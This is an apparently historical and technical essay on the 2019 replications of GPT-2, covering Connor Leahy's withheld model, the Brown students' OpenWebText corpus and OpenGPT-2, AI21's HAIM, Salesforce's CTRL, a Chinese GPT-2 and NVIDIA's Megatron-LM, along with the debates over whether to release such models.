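OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once. He spent about an hour talking to Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and to Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of GPT-2's creators. They told him that OpenAI had debated the decision far more than its announcement suggested. Clark also described possible dangers of the model and explained a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was impressed by their openness but still inclined to release his model.

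Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind. He argued that whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous, someone would eventually build a model that was. By then, researchers would need to be in the habit of waiting when one of them raised a safety concern, and they could only form that habit on cases where less was at stake. If the first laboratory to hold something back saw a rival publish a copy within months, the next would have less reason to do the same.

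Leahy accepted this in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, published on 13 June. He stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself. He now wanted a research culture in which people could delay a release to evaluate it without fear of ridicule or of losing credit to someone faster, even if their concerns later proved wrong.

The argument has some force when many groups can build the same thing, because only one of them needs to publish it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Suppose there are six, that release really would be harmful, and that each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If a norm of deferring to the most worried group cuts each group's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one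 publishes falls to 11%. But the norm also lets the most easily alarmed group block release, which is a drawback when the alarm is false, as Leahy thought it probably was for GPT-2.

### A gesture with a weak model

Critics pointed out that Leahy was giving up very little by withholding the model. One commenter online called the decision purely symbolic, since the model was worse than one OpenAI had already published and so could harm nobody, while people without corporate backing might have learned something from it. The same commenter suspected that status played a part. Leahy had announced a historic feat and failed, so refusing on principle to release the model looked better than quietly uploading it, and important people had been kind to him.

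Leahy agreed that the decision was "mostly symbolic". He said he wanted to signal good-faith cooperation because someone would eventually succeed where he had failed, and cooperation should be the default before then. He added that learning the model was weak had made him more inclined to release it, apologize and move on. This doesn't fit the theory about status well, and neither does his hour with OpenAI's researchers, who had plenty of status and did not persuade him.

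Leahy's one remaining practical reason was that someone might use his weights as a "shortcut", starting from them to train a better model for less. The saving would probably have been small, because a language model improves fastest at the beginning of training and a successful run at this size should pass his scores early. He had also already published the code and the instructions for collecting the data, which would save an imitator more of the 200 hours than the weights could.

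Withholding the weights did make the result harder for others to check. In September, three months after Leahy had conceded the failure, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) still wrote in *Pretrained AI Models* that a student had "purportedly reproduced" GPT-2 and had not released the model for verification. The three Salesforce researchers doubted that this kind of restraint could work. They argued that competition on public leaderboards creates a momentum few researchers can resist, and that news that something is possible spurs others on more than a detailed description would. Leahy's first week fits that account well, since he raced to match a published result and announced it before testing it. His second week fits less well, although he stopped only because outsiders contacted him, and they might never have done so if he had kept his plan private.

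There is little sign that Leahy's decision to withhold his model influenced anyone else. When OpenAI argued in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible", it cited the company Hugging Face and the Grover team, which had both decided to hold back their larger models in May, before Leahy had published anything. The Brown University group released its own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August. Leahy released his only after OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November.

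## OpenWebText and OpenGPT-2: the Brown University replication, August 2019

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, a replication of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Leahy had tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring and failed. OpenGPT-2 scored close to GPT-2, and Gokaslan and Cohen let anyone download the weights. OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model a few days earlier but was still withholding the largest one.

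OpenAI had also withheld WebText, so the students first had to rebuild the training data. They published their version, OpenWebTextCorpus, before OpenAI released its sample of WebText in May. The corpus has stayed in use much longer than the model, and researchers were still training and testing on it in 2026.

### Rebuilding WebText

Other people had the same idea within days of OpenAI's announcement. A developer known on GitHub as eukaryote31 wrote a program to collect and download the pages linked on Reddit, and the Brown students started from a modified version of it. The original program appears to be the project that ecosyste.ms lists under a different account name, with a creation date of 18 February 2019, four days after the announcement. According to the notes in *OpenWebText*, a later copy of the project, eukaryote31 borrowed the code that downloads the pages from another programmer,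 jcpeterson. Several of these projects share the name OpenWebText, but researchers usually use it for Gokaslan and Cohen's text.

Gokaslan and colleagues described the process in their August post, and Gokaslan and Cohen (2019), in *OpenWebText Corpus*, their announcement of the dataset, gave a few more details. The students worked in seven steps:

1. They went through Pushshift, a regularly updated archive of Reddit posts, and took the links from posts with more than 3 upvotes.
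2. They dropped repeated links, links to Wikipedia, and links to files unlikely to contain readable text, such as videos, PDFs and style sheets.
3. They shuffled the remaining links and divided them among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel.
4. They extracted the text with Newspaper, the program that OpenAI, the Grover team and Leahy had also used.
5. They kept only English pages, which they identified with fastText, a Facebook library that can recognize the language of a text.
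6. They removed near-duplicates.
7. They removed documents with fewer than 128 tokens, because the short ones tended to be less coherent.

This left 8,013,769 documents. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* puts the text at 39.8 GB, or about 5,000 bytes per document. The text comes to 9.04 billion tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, according to *openwebtext dataset*, the notes to a script that prepares the corpus for training.

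### How the near-duplicate filter works

A news-agency story may appear on dozens of sites, each with its own headline or a trimmed last paragraph. Comparing web addresses will not catch these copies, and a model that trains on all of them gives that story far too much weight. The students therefore compared the texts themselves. They broke each document into overlapping fragments of five words, called 5-grams, and measured how far the sets of fragments overlapped. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

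similarity = fragments found in both documents / fragments found in either document

For example, the sentence "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday morning before a large crowd" has 13 words and therefore nine 5-grams, the first being "The mayor opened the new".

- If a second version ends in "audience" instead of "crowd", only the last fragment changes. The two versions share 8 fragments out of 10 different ones, for a similarity of 0.8. That is above the students' threshold of 0.5, so the filter treats them as duplicates.
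- If a third version has "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", the change affects all five fragments that contain the word. It shares only 4 fragments out of 14 with the original, for a similarity of 0.29, and both versions stay.

The second result is low because the example is so short. In a 500-word article, the same change of day would affect only five of the 496 fragments, and the similarity would be 0.98. The filter is less reliable when a copy sits inside a longer page. If one site prints a 400-word story and another prints the same story followed by 500 words of its own, the similarity is 396/896, or 0.44, so the filter keeps both pages and the corpus contains the story twice.

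Comparing every document with every other is impractical, since even the 8 million that survived would make 32 trillion pairs. The students used locality-sensitive hashing, which finds likely matches without checking every pair. *WebText Background*, written for OpenWebText2, a later version of the corpus, identifies their method as MinHash. A hash function turns each fragment into an arbitrary-looking number, and the program records only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, because any fragment in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the documents agree only if they share that fragment.

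The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into groups, say 20 groups of five numbers. It then compares two documents only if they agree on all five numbers in at least one group. For a pair with similarity s, the chance of a comparison is

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

which is 99.96% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 5% at 0.3. The students did not give their own settings. They promised in the announcement to release more code soon, but the makers of OpenWebText2 later found the original code unavailable and wrote their own.

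### Where the copy differs from WebText

The students called the corpus a beta version and invited improvements because OpenAI had published little about WebText. The table compares the two corpora. WebText's document lengths come from the roughly 260,000 documents that OpenAI published in May.

| | WebText | OpenWebTextCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes required | at least 3 | more than 3 |
| Latest links | December 2017 | December 2017 |
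| Text extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper |
| Near-duplicates | unspecified cleaning | removed above 0.5 similarity |
| Shortest document | 40 GPT-2 tokens | 128 tokens, counted differently |
| Longest document | 1,024 GPT-2 tokens | no limit |
| Documents | slightly over 8 million | 8,013,769 |
| Text | about 40 GB | 39.8 GB |

The totals are very close, but that does not mean the two collections contain the same pages. The students downloaded theirs in 2019, more than a year after OpenAI's cutoff, and by then some pages must have changed or disappeared. The difference in the vote threshold may come only from loose wording in the students' post.

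Gokaslan and colleagues found the differences in document length when they examined OpenAI's sample, and they added them to the post as errata. They had counted 128 ordinary tokens, not the word pieces of GPT-2's vocabulary, so their minimum was more than three times as high as OpenAI's. The higher minimum probably made little difference to the model, because even if one WebText document in ten fell below it, those documents would hold only about 1% of WebText's text.

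Most likely, OpenAI cut the WebText documents to 1,024 tokens, the length of GPT-2's context, before publishing the sample, and neither corpus had a length limit. If WebText's 8 million documents make up 40 GB, the average document has 5,000 bytes. At OpenWebTextCorpus's rate of about 4.4 bytes per token, that is more than 1,100 tokens, which is longer than the longest document in the sample.

The Wikipedia filter matters more for the results. Both teams removed Wikipedia, but the students could not find out whether their criteria matched OpenAI's. If their filter missed more of Wikipedia than OpenAI's did, their model would have an unfair advantage on WikiText.

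A later experiment suggests that OpenWebText is close to WebText. *Part 1* (2020), a blog post about training language models, describes a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI's model of that size. The newer model had a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, while OpenAI's model, which was trained on WebText, had 17. OpenAI's model therefore predicted OpenWebText well, partly because it had probably seen many of the same pages.

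### Turning Grover into GPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the Grover team's training code, which already worked for a model of this size and design, and changed what the model learned to predict. They replaced Grover's separate fields for the headline, author and so on with a single stream of text for each document, as in GPT-2.

The Brown researchers left Grover's settings almost unchanged because Grover had trained on a similarly large body of text. This meant they did not need to guess the learning-rate schedule that OpenAI had withheld. The post does not give the length of the run, but if they also kept Grover's batch size and number of steps, the model made about 46 passes through the corpus, compared with Grover's 20 through RealNews.

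The computing power came from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, the Google programme that had also lent Leahy his processors. The students valued a training run at about $50,000.

Leahy and the Brown students had the same lender, a model of the same size and data from the same kind of source. The clearest difference is that Leahy wrote his own training code and chose his own settings, while the students inherited code and settings that had already produced a good model. This strengthens the case that a fault in training, not the data, spoiled Leahy's model. It also makes Adafactor a less likely cause, assuming the students kept it along with Grover's other settings.

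Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that two master's students "with no prior experience in language modeling" had replicated many of the GPT-2 paper's results. The post shows some signs of inexperience, such as calling OpenAI's tokenizer a "Binary Pattern Encoder" when the method is called byte-pair encoding. But the claim makes the work sound easier than it was. One reader pointed out that one student already had a peer-reviewed paper on language processing and the other had several on computer vision. Their co-authors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were Brown professors, and Pavlick specialized in language. The students also relied on the Grover team's code and OpenAI's tokenizer, so their success shows what capable newcomers could do once experts had published most of the parts.

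### How well OpenGPT-2 predicted text

The students compared the perplexities of OpenGPT-2 and GPT-2 on four datasets, including WikiText2 and WikiText-103, without training their model on any of them. They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". Most of OpenGPT-2's scores were slightly worse than GPT-2's.

In an online discussion of the post, the researcher who had made the two WikiText tests and had held records on them called the replication's scores nearly equal to GPT-2's and markedly better than those of OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI's two largest models were more than four points apart on WikiText-103, so a copy could score worse than GPT-2 and still clearly better than the 774-million-parameter model. The researcher also doubted that OpenAI would get exactly the same scores if it trained GPT-2 again, because training starts from random values.

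Differences in scoring could also explain a small gap. A team that cleaned the test texts slightly differently from OpenAI might score a point or two worse even if its model were no worse. The Brown students could not rule this out because OpenAI, which had helped Leahy with his evaluation in June, did not answer their requests.

A more serious objection was that perplexity measures only part of what OpenAI had claimed for GPT-2. The GPT-2 paper is titled "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", and much of it concerns tasks that OpenAI had not trained the model to do, such as translation, summarization and answering questions. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples. One critic wanted to see such results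 before accepting that anyone had replicated GPT-2, especially since earlier announcements had not held up.

The critic was right that the students had not shown this. Still, two models with the same design and size, similar data and similar perplexity probably have similar abilities. The students had much better evidence than Leahy had when he announced his model, because they tested theirs on standard texts before publishing it.

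### The recycling sample

Readers could also compare the two models' writing. OpenAI had published GPT-2's continuation of the prompt "Recycling is good for the world. NO! YOU COULD NOT BE MORE WRONG!!", and the students gave OpenGPT-2 the same prompt.

GPT-2's version is absurd but consistently argues against recycling. It blames recycling for global warming, obesity, heart disease and cancer, then moves on to the economy. OpenGPT-2's version also opposes recycling at first, complaining that it takes time, money and energy. But it then proposes more recycling under the local council, raises concerns about plastic in the oceans, and finally urges the reader to join a recycling network.

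Qian Ming's QbitAI article *Someone Has Made a Chinese GPT-2* (2019) printed the beginnings of both texts and left readers to decide which was better. Opinion on Reddit was divided, and some users thought the copy's writing was bad. But one sample from each model is very weak evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that getting a good text from GPT-2 took a few tries, and that even on familiar subjects only about half the samples were reasonable. The students did not say how many samples they had generated before choosing theirs.

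People who tried the model also noticed that its text could stop and start again on an unrelated subject, as when a political speech gave way to a blurb for a book about the paranormal. The model had learned this from its training examples, which often ran from the end of one web page into the start of the next, with a marker between them. A popular website for trying OpenAI's GPT-2 hid the same behavior by cutting off everything after the marker, so these jumps didn't show that the replication was worse.

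### Why the students released it

Gokaslan and colleagues published the weights and a notebook on Google Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's machines, so users could generate text without owning suitable hardware. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. They said many interested parties could do the same, so withholding their copy would protect nobody. They also repeated the Grover team's argument that the best defence against machine-written text is a model that can write it.

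Cohen made the second point more strongly to MIT Technology Review, arguing that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

The first argument somewhat misdescribes OpenAI's position. OpenAI had hoped only for a delay, and it had gained six months by the time OpenGPT-2 appeared. But the students' result showed that OpenAI could gain little more time. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that a staged release was not very useful for work this easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent for later projects.

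Critics replied that "replicable" depends on who is trying. A government could easily pay $50,000, but someone who wanted to flood a forum for fun would never pay that much, and neither would most small-time fraudsters. For them, a free download made far more difference than knowing that others could train such a model. Some readers also disputed the price, recalling an earlier version of the post that put the students' total spending, including trial runs, at $500,000. The final version does not mention this figure. If they remembered correctly, the first successful copy cost ten times as much as the next one would, and the students had spared later replicators most of the expense.

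This is the best objection to the release because it concerns people the price would have stopped, but the extra risk was probably small. Anyone could already download OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model, which was half the size and not much weaker, and OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use of the versions it had released by August.

The students did not address the argument that had persuaded Leahy in June, that researchers should practise holding back when little is at stake. Jack Clark of OpenAI made a similar case to MIT Technology Review, arguing that if the field ever builds much more capable systems, it will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was trying to supply one. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, had likewise defended OpenAI's choice as part of a lasting habit of considering how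 people might misuse a model. On this view, releasing OpenGPT-2 did damage even if the model was harmless, because it weakened that habit. But the habit needed wider agreement than OpenAI had in 2019, since any two students could break it and the Brown group had never agreed to it.

### The corpus after 2019

OpenGPT-2 lost most of its purpose in November, when OpenAI released the original. The corpus did not, because OpenAI never released WebText.

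Facebook was one of the first to use OpenWebText, in the training data for RoBERTa, its improved version of BERT. NVIDIA included it in the data for its 8.3-billion-parameter model. OpenAI then built the detector it published in November 2019 on RoBERTa, so it was detecting GPT-2's writing with a model trained partly on the public copy of GPT-2's training data. The Brown students had argued that defenders needed their generator, but their data was more useful for this detector.

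For the first few years nobody counted the downloads, because the students hosted the files on Google Drive. In May 2020 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues deposited a 12.9 GB compressed copy in the research archive Zenodo (*OpenWebText*, 2020). Hugging Face also hosts the corpus and counts downloads. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, it was the most downloaded of the site's 20,000 datasets from February into April 2023. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February and were close to 500,000 a month by the spring. Gokaslan called the corpus "a de facto industry standard".

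These figures overstate the number of users. An automated job can fetch the same dataset every time it runs, and 1.2 million complete copies would come to about 15 million GB in one month. There are no earlier counts, so the figures are not evidence that interest suddenly began in 2023. Gokaslan and Cohen suspected that the new chatbots had caused a surge, which is plausible because many people were training a small language model for the first time that year.

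Gokaslan and Cohen's licence for OpenWebText gives up all their rights in the packaging of the corpus, but they stated that they did not own the text inside it. Copyright holders can ask for their material to be removed from the next release.

Other researchers built OpenWebText2, a larger successor that covers Reddit links from 2005 to April 2020. Its cleaned version has 17.1 million documents and 65.9 GB of text. The researchers kept the threshold of 3 votes and the MinHash filter, but included every language and published the code for every stage. EleutherAI, the collective that Leahy co-founded, made OpenWebText2 one of the 22 datasets in the Pile, a large public collection for training language models.

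The original corpus remains in use, partly because it is small by current standards and does not change. Researchers often use it to study diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks or noise and fill in many tokens at once, whereas GPT-2 generates one token at a time. Gokaslan has worked on these models, and a catalogue entry by Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), *OpenWebText Corpus*, links the dataset to a paper they wrote together. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) used a diffusion model trained on the corpus to test ways of choosing which tokens to fill in together. The researchers scored the output by its perplexity under the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, on the principle that good text should have a low perplexity under a competent model.

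That test favors dull and repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Some methods in the study got low perplexities with very repetitive text. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) therefore uses the corpus as a reference for variety. The researchers measured the entropy of its word pieces, which is higher when a text uses many different ones more evenly, and got 5.44. They adjusted each model's sampling until the entropy of its output was as close as possible to that figure, and only then compared perplexities.

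Because WebText is unavailable, researchers still use OpenWebText, the students' reconstruction, as a stand-in for GPT-2's training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tests how well GPT-2 predicts familiar and unfamiliar text after further training on artificial text. The familiar text is the first 5 million tokens of OpenWebText, and the unfamiliar text comes from two newer web collections.

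## Company models of GPT-2's size: HAIM, CTRL and others

In August and September 2019, AI21 Labs and Salesforce presented language models trained on reconstructions of WebText, though Salesforce also used much other data. Both companies wanted to give users more control over the text rather than to reproduce GPT-2. GPT-2's users could control the text only through the wording of the prompt. A third company, Hugging Face, had decided in May not to release a large conversational model. Among the models in this section, the closest copy of GPT-2 was a Chinese version that the developer Zhibo Zhang trained late in the year.

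### HAIM: writing toward a given ending

AI21 Labs was a Tel Aviv startup with a team of 20. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, founded it with Ori Goshen, according to Synced's *Israeli AI Research Company Led by Stanford Professor and MobileEye CEO* (2019). Generators that only continue an opening often drift off the subject or contradict what came before. AI21's system, HAIM, takes an opening and an ending and writes the text between them, at a length the user can adjust.

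HAIM's name came from the model. Researchers gave it an opening about a team that needed a name and an ending in which everybody agreed that the name was great for a language generator. The model filled the gap with "HAIM", and the researchers then made the letters stand for Halfway Acceptable Interpolating Machine.

GPT-2 cannot easily do this, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. The probability of a middle section, given both ends, is proportional to a product:

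p(middle | opening, ending) ∝ p(middle | opening) × p(ending | opening, middle)

GPT-2 can generate a middle using the first factor, but it can calculate the second only when the middle is complete, so a user would have to generate many middles and keep the few that made the chosen ending likely. It is more efficient to train a model that reads the ending before writing the middle. This can be done by moving the ending in front of the middle in the training texts, much as Grover puts an article's known fields before the missing one. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) reports that filling a gap is still generally harder than continuing a text, and that it worked better on computer code than on prose.

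AI21's public demonstration ran HAIM-Large, a 345-million-parameter model trained on the 40 GB OpenWebText dataset. TechTarget's *Wordtune AI tool from AI21 Labs rewrites sentences using NLG*, an article about a writing assistant that AI21 launched in October 2020, says the company also developed a version with 1.5 billion parameters. This may be HAIM-1.5, a successor that AI21 released some time after the first demonstration, according to KrASIA's *Israel's AI21 Labs builds deep tech to reinvent how we read*. It is therefore unclear whether AI21 was holding back a finished 1.5-billion-parameter model in August 2019 or had yet to train one.

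AI21 justified its choice by saying that the 345-million-parameter version was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". OpenAI quoted this explanation in its August timeline. The reasoning is sensible up to a point, because a model no more capable than one anybody can already download adds little risk. But HAIM also let users fix an article's conclusion in advance, which a GPT-2 of the same size did not offer and which could help a propagandist. The reasoning also made AI21's limit depend on other groups' decisions. When OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter model later that month, AI21 could by the same reasoning have released a model more than twice as large.

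### Control codes in CTRL

Salesforce, a business-software company, published a larger and more open model in September. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1.63-billion-parameter language model guided by a "control code", a label at the start of the text that names the kind of text to follow.

Given the prompt "A knife" and the code *Reviews*, CTRL generates a review by a satisfied customer, who says that the knife does the job well and that her husband uses it to cut up his own meat. With the code *Horror*, it continues the same prompt with a passage that includes a scream and a weeping spider.

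Nobody had to label the training data by hand to make this work, because the source of a text supplies its code. Amazon reviews get *Reviews*, and a Reddit forum for scary stories gets *Horror*. Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences and put the code for its source in front of each one. The model then learns the usual next-token probabilities with the code c as an extra condition:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

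CTRL has more than 50 control codes, and users can add detail to some of them. For example, the code *Reviews* followed by "Rating: 1.0" produces a complaint, even with no other prompt. Other codes make the model answer questions or translate.

CTRL's probabilities can also be used to infer which source a sentence came from. If every source is equally likely at the outset, the probability that a sentence belongs to a source is proportional to the probability the model gives the sentence under that source's control code. In the notes that accompany the software, Keskar and colleagues try "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent". Its perplexity is 21.2 under *Legal* and 24.6 under *Finance*. If the sentence's eight words are eight tokens, *Legal* is (24.6/21.2)⁸, or about 3.3, times as likely as *Finance*.

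CTRL's source attribution shows which sources tend to contain wording similar to a given text. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* goes too far in presenting it as a way to identify the training data that most influenced the text. Even a full stop can change the result. "Global warming is a lie" is attributed first to a forum for unpopular opinions if it ends with a full stop, but to a forum for simple explanations if it doesn't.

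Keskar and colleagues also changed how CTRL chooses words. Always taking the most probable token leads to repetitive text, while choosing at random sometimes produces a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one a higher probability. CTRL takes the token with the highest score, but first divides the score of every token it has already used by about 1.2. A used token with a score of 6 therefore drops to 5 and ranks below a new token with a score of 5.5.

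### CTRL's data, hardware and design

CTRL was trained on 140 GB of text, more than three times as much as GPT-2. The text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, posts from 45 Reddit forums, news, Amazon reviews, parliamentary and United Nations translations, and question-and-answer datasets. Salesforce also collected its own version of OpenWebText using a modified copy of the jcpeterson code, which the Brown students' predecessor had already used.

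The training run took about two weeks on 256 third-generation TPU cores, as Grover-Mega's did. It ran for 800,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. If those numbers apply to the version with 512-token sequences, it processed about 419 billion tokens, the same number as Grover.

Memory was also a problem for CTRL, so Keskar and colleagues chose Adagrad, an older method for computing updates that stores one running total per parameter, while Adam stores two averages. This saved about 6.5 GB in 32-bit format. Smaller models learned about as fast with Adagrad as with Adam, while Adafactor, which Leahy and the Grover team used, gave mixed results.

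Like GPT-2, CTRL is a stack of Transformer layers that predicts the next token, with layer normalization at the input of each block, but Salesforce changed much of the rest.

| | GPT-2 | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Numbers per token | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | about 250,000 tokens |
| Parameters in the layers | about 1.47 billion | about 1.32 billion |
| Parameters in the vocabulary table | about 0.08 billion | about 0.32 billion |
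| Training sequences | 1,024 tokens | 256 or 512 tokens |
| Information about word order | learned in training | fixed formula |

The parameter rows follow from the dimensions of the two networks. They show that CTRL, which Salesforce announced as the largest language model yet released to the public, was larger than GPT-2 because of its vocabulary. Each of the 250,000 tokens needs its own list of 1,280 numbers, and these lists make up about a fifth of the model. CTRL's layers, which do most of the computation, hold fewer parameters than GPT-2's.

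Keskar and colleagues argued that CTRL's short sequences were only a small disadvantage, because a vocabulary about four times as large as in similar models makes the length in characters comparable. This is doubtful. GPT-2's 1,024 tokens cover about 4,500 bytes of web text, at an average of about 4.4 bytes each. CTRL would need 8.8 bytes per token to cover as much with 512, and most English words are shorter than that, even with the space. CTRL can write longer texts by moving its window forward, but the beginning then falls outside it.

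CTRL's ability to predict text is hard to compare with GPT-2's because Keskar and colleagues demonstrated the model with samples and reported no scores on WikiText or LAMBADA. A WikiText score would have meant little anyway, since CTRL's training data included Wikipedia.

### Why Salesforce published the weights

Salesforce released two full-size versions of CTRL, one for each sequence length, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Salesforce did not release the training data, but it promised to release the training code and advice on collecting similar text.

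Like the Grover team, Salesforce argued that defenders need access to generators. It added that openness lets other scientists check and repeat the work. Keskar and colleagues also cited historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums fail to control technologies with both good and bad uses. In place of withholding, they took several precautions:

- Experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, reviewed the release in advance, and Salesforce consulted outside members of its own ethics council.
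- The team wrote out scenarios of misuse. One of the questions it considered was how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story.
- A code of conduct asked users not to promote or profit from violence, hate, environmental destruction or abuse of human rights. It had no legal force.
- Salesforce asked users to email the team about what they were doing with the model, and planned to watch for uses itself.

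The last of these fits an argument in a companion paper by Varshney and colleagues, who wrote that users, more than producers, find new functions for a technology. Their example was American farmers who used the Ford Model T to run washing machines and butter churns. Adapting a trained model costs far less than training one, so its makers cannot list all its uses beforehand and have to keep looking for new ones after release.

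That is a good reason to monitor, but monitoring is weak protection against deliberate misuse. Someone running a disinformation campaign will not tell Salesforce, and the company could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. The outside review was more useful because the reviewers had not spent months building the model.

CTRL also made one of OpenAI's fears, that language models would be used to write fake news, more concrete. Each page in Salesforce's version of OpenWebText begins with its web address, so users can invent an address and have the model write the page. Keskar and colleagues invented three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The first address was dated September 2007, three months after Blair had left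 office, so the model matched the period but got the facts wrong, though such an error might not matter to a forger. Still, Grover could already imitate a named news site on a chosen date, and OpenGPT-2 was free to download, so CTRL probably added little to what a forger could do. In November Solaiman and colleagues reported no significant move toward misuse of language models, but they monitored public forums and could not see what governments or skilled criminals did.

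Researchers used CTRL's weights. *Plug and Play Language Models* (December 2019) compared CTRL with the paper's own method of steering a model. CTRL had codes matching five of the seven topics tested, but none for the military or space. This gap shows the main limit of control codes, which is that Salesforce had to choose them before training. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in language models' output, generated text with CTRL using its codes for Wikipedia, opinions and casual thoughts.

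### Hugging Face's chatbot

Hugging Face, which develops software for language models, released a demonstration of a conversational system in May 2019. According to OpenAI's timeline, the system was built on GPT-2 models, and the company decided not to release the large one. Solaiman and colleagues write more broadly that the company withheld "some of its internal language models". Neither account gives the model's size or says that Hugging Face trained it from scratch, so neither is evidence of another replication.

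The company published an ethical analysis with the demonstration. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019), the analysis described how people could misuse the system and suggested ways to recognize other people's misleading chatbots. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, counts the decision among the early signs that OpenAI's caution was influencing others.

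### A Chinese GPT-2

Zhibo Zhang's GPT2-ML copied GPT-2's design. Zhang (2019) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model and training scripts he simplified from Grover's. The repository dates from 5 November 2019, according to ecosyste.ms.

Zhang's main change was to use BERT's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens. He trained the model on about 15 GB of Chinese text from two public collections. The run took 100,000 steps on 256 third-generation TPU cores, which Google lent through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, as it had for Leahy and the Brown students. If Zhang kept Grover's batch size, the model processed about 52 billion tokens, an eighth as many as Grover-Mega. Chinese characters usually take 3 bytes each, and BERT's tokenizer treats most of them as single tokens, so 52 billion tokens would be roughly ten passes through the text.

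Zhang's first model was much larger than those of an earlier Chinese GPT-2 project. Qian Ming had reported in August that the project's larger model had about 80 million parameters and was trained on four gaming graphics cards. Zhang later added a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on about 30 GB of text for 220,000 steps, according to his updated notes. He published the weights of both models and an online notebook for trying the first, but no test scores. GPT2-ML therefore replicates GPT-2's size and design in another language, but whether it wrote Chinese as well as GPT-2 wrote English is unknown.

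### Four release decisions

| Model | Relation to GPT-2's design | What the public got | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's chatbot, May | built on GPT-2 | a demonstration, without the large model | possible misuse |
| HAIM, August | changed the task | a demonstration at 345 million parameters | no larger than models already public |
| CTRL, September | changed the vocabulary, training text and much of the network | full weights | openness, and tools for defenders |
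| GPT2-ML, November | copied, with a Chinese tokenizer | full weights | academic research |

Crootof points out that a laboratory can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a release. That favours waiting when the dangers are unclear, though she warns that a strict rule of waiting would also block useful research. Hugging Face and AI21 could still publish more later, while Salesforce released its model in full and relied on its advance review having been right.

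She also warns that a company may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. AI21 went on to sell a writing assistant, so it had a commercial reason to keep its best models private, whatever it believed about misuse. Salesforce earned its money from other software and gave up less by publishing. Crootof proposes that companies disclose what a withheld system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the stated danger is credible. Outsiders could judge little from AI21's comparison of parameter counts, because it left out the one thing HAIM could do that GPT-2 could not.

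## Megatron-LM: dividing one model among many GPUs

By August 2019 NVIDIA had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model based on GPT-2's design. The Grover team, Leahy and Salesforce had each fitted about 1.5 billion parameters onto a TPU core by replacing Adam with an optimizer that needs less memory. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) kept Adam and divided every layer of the model among eight GPUs, a technique engineers now call tensor parallelism.

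### Why the model did not fit on one GPU

NVIDIA trained on its V100 GPUs, which have 32 GB of memory each. To save time, a V100 does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, but training also needs more precise 32-bit copies to apply the updates. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on the same problem, list what Adam then stores for each parameter:

| Stored value | Bytes |
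|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit copy | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The total is the same as in ordinary 32-bit training, and engineers still use it for planning, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). For NVIDIA's model it comes to

8.3 billion parameters × 16 bytes ≈ 133 GB

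which is more than four V100s can hold. A leaner optimizer could not have closed the gap, because the 16-bit parameters and gradients alone take 33 GB.

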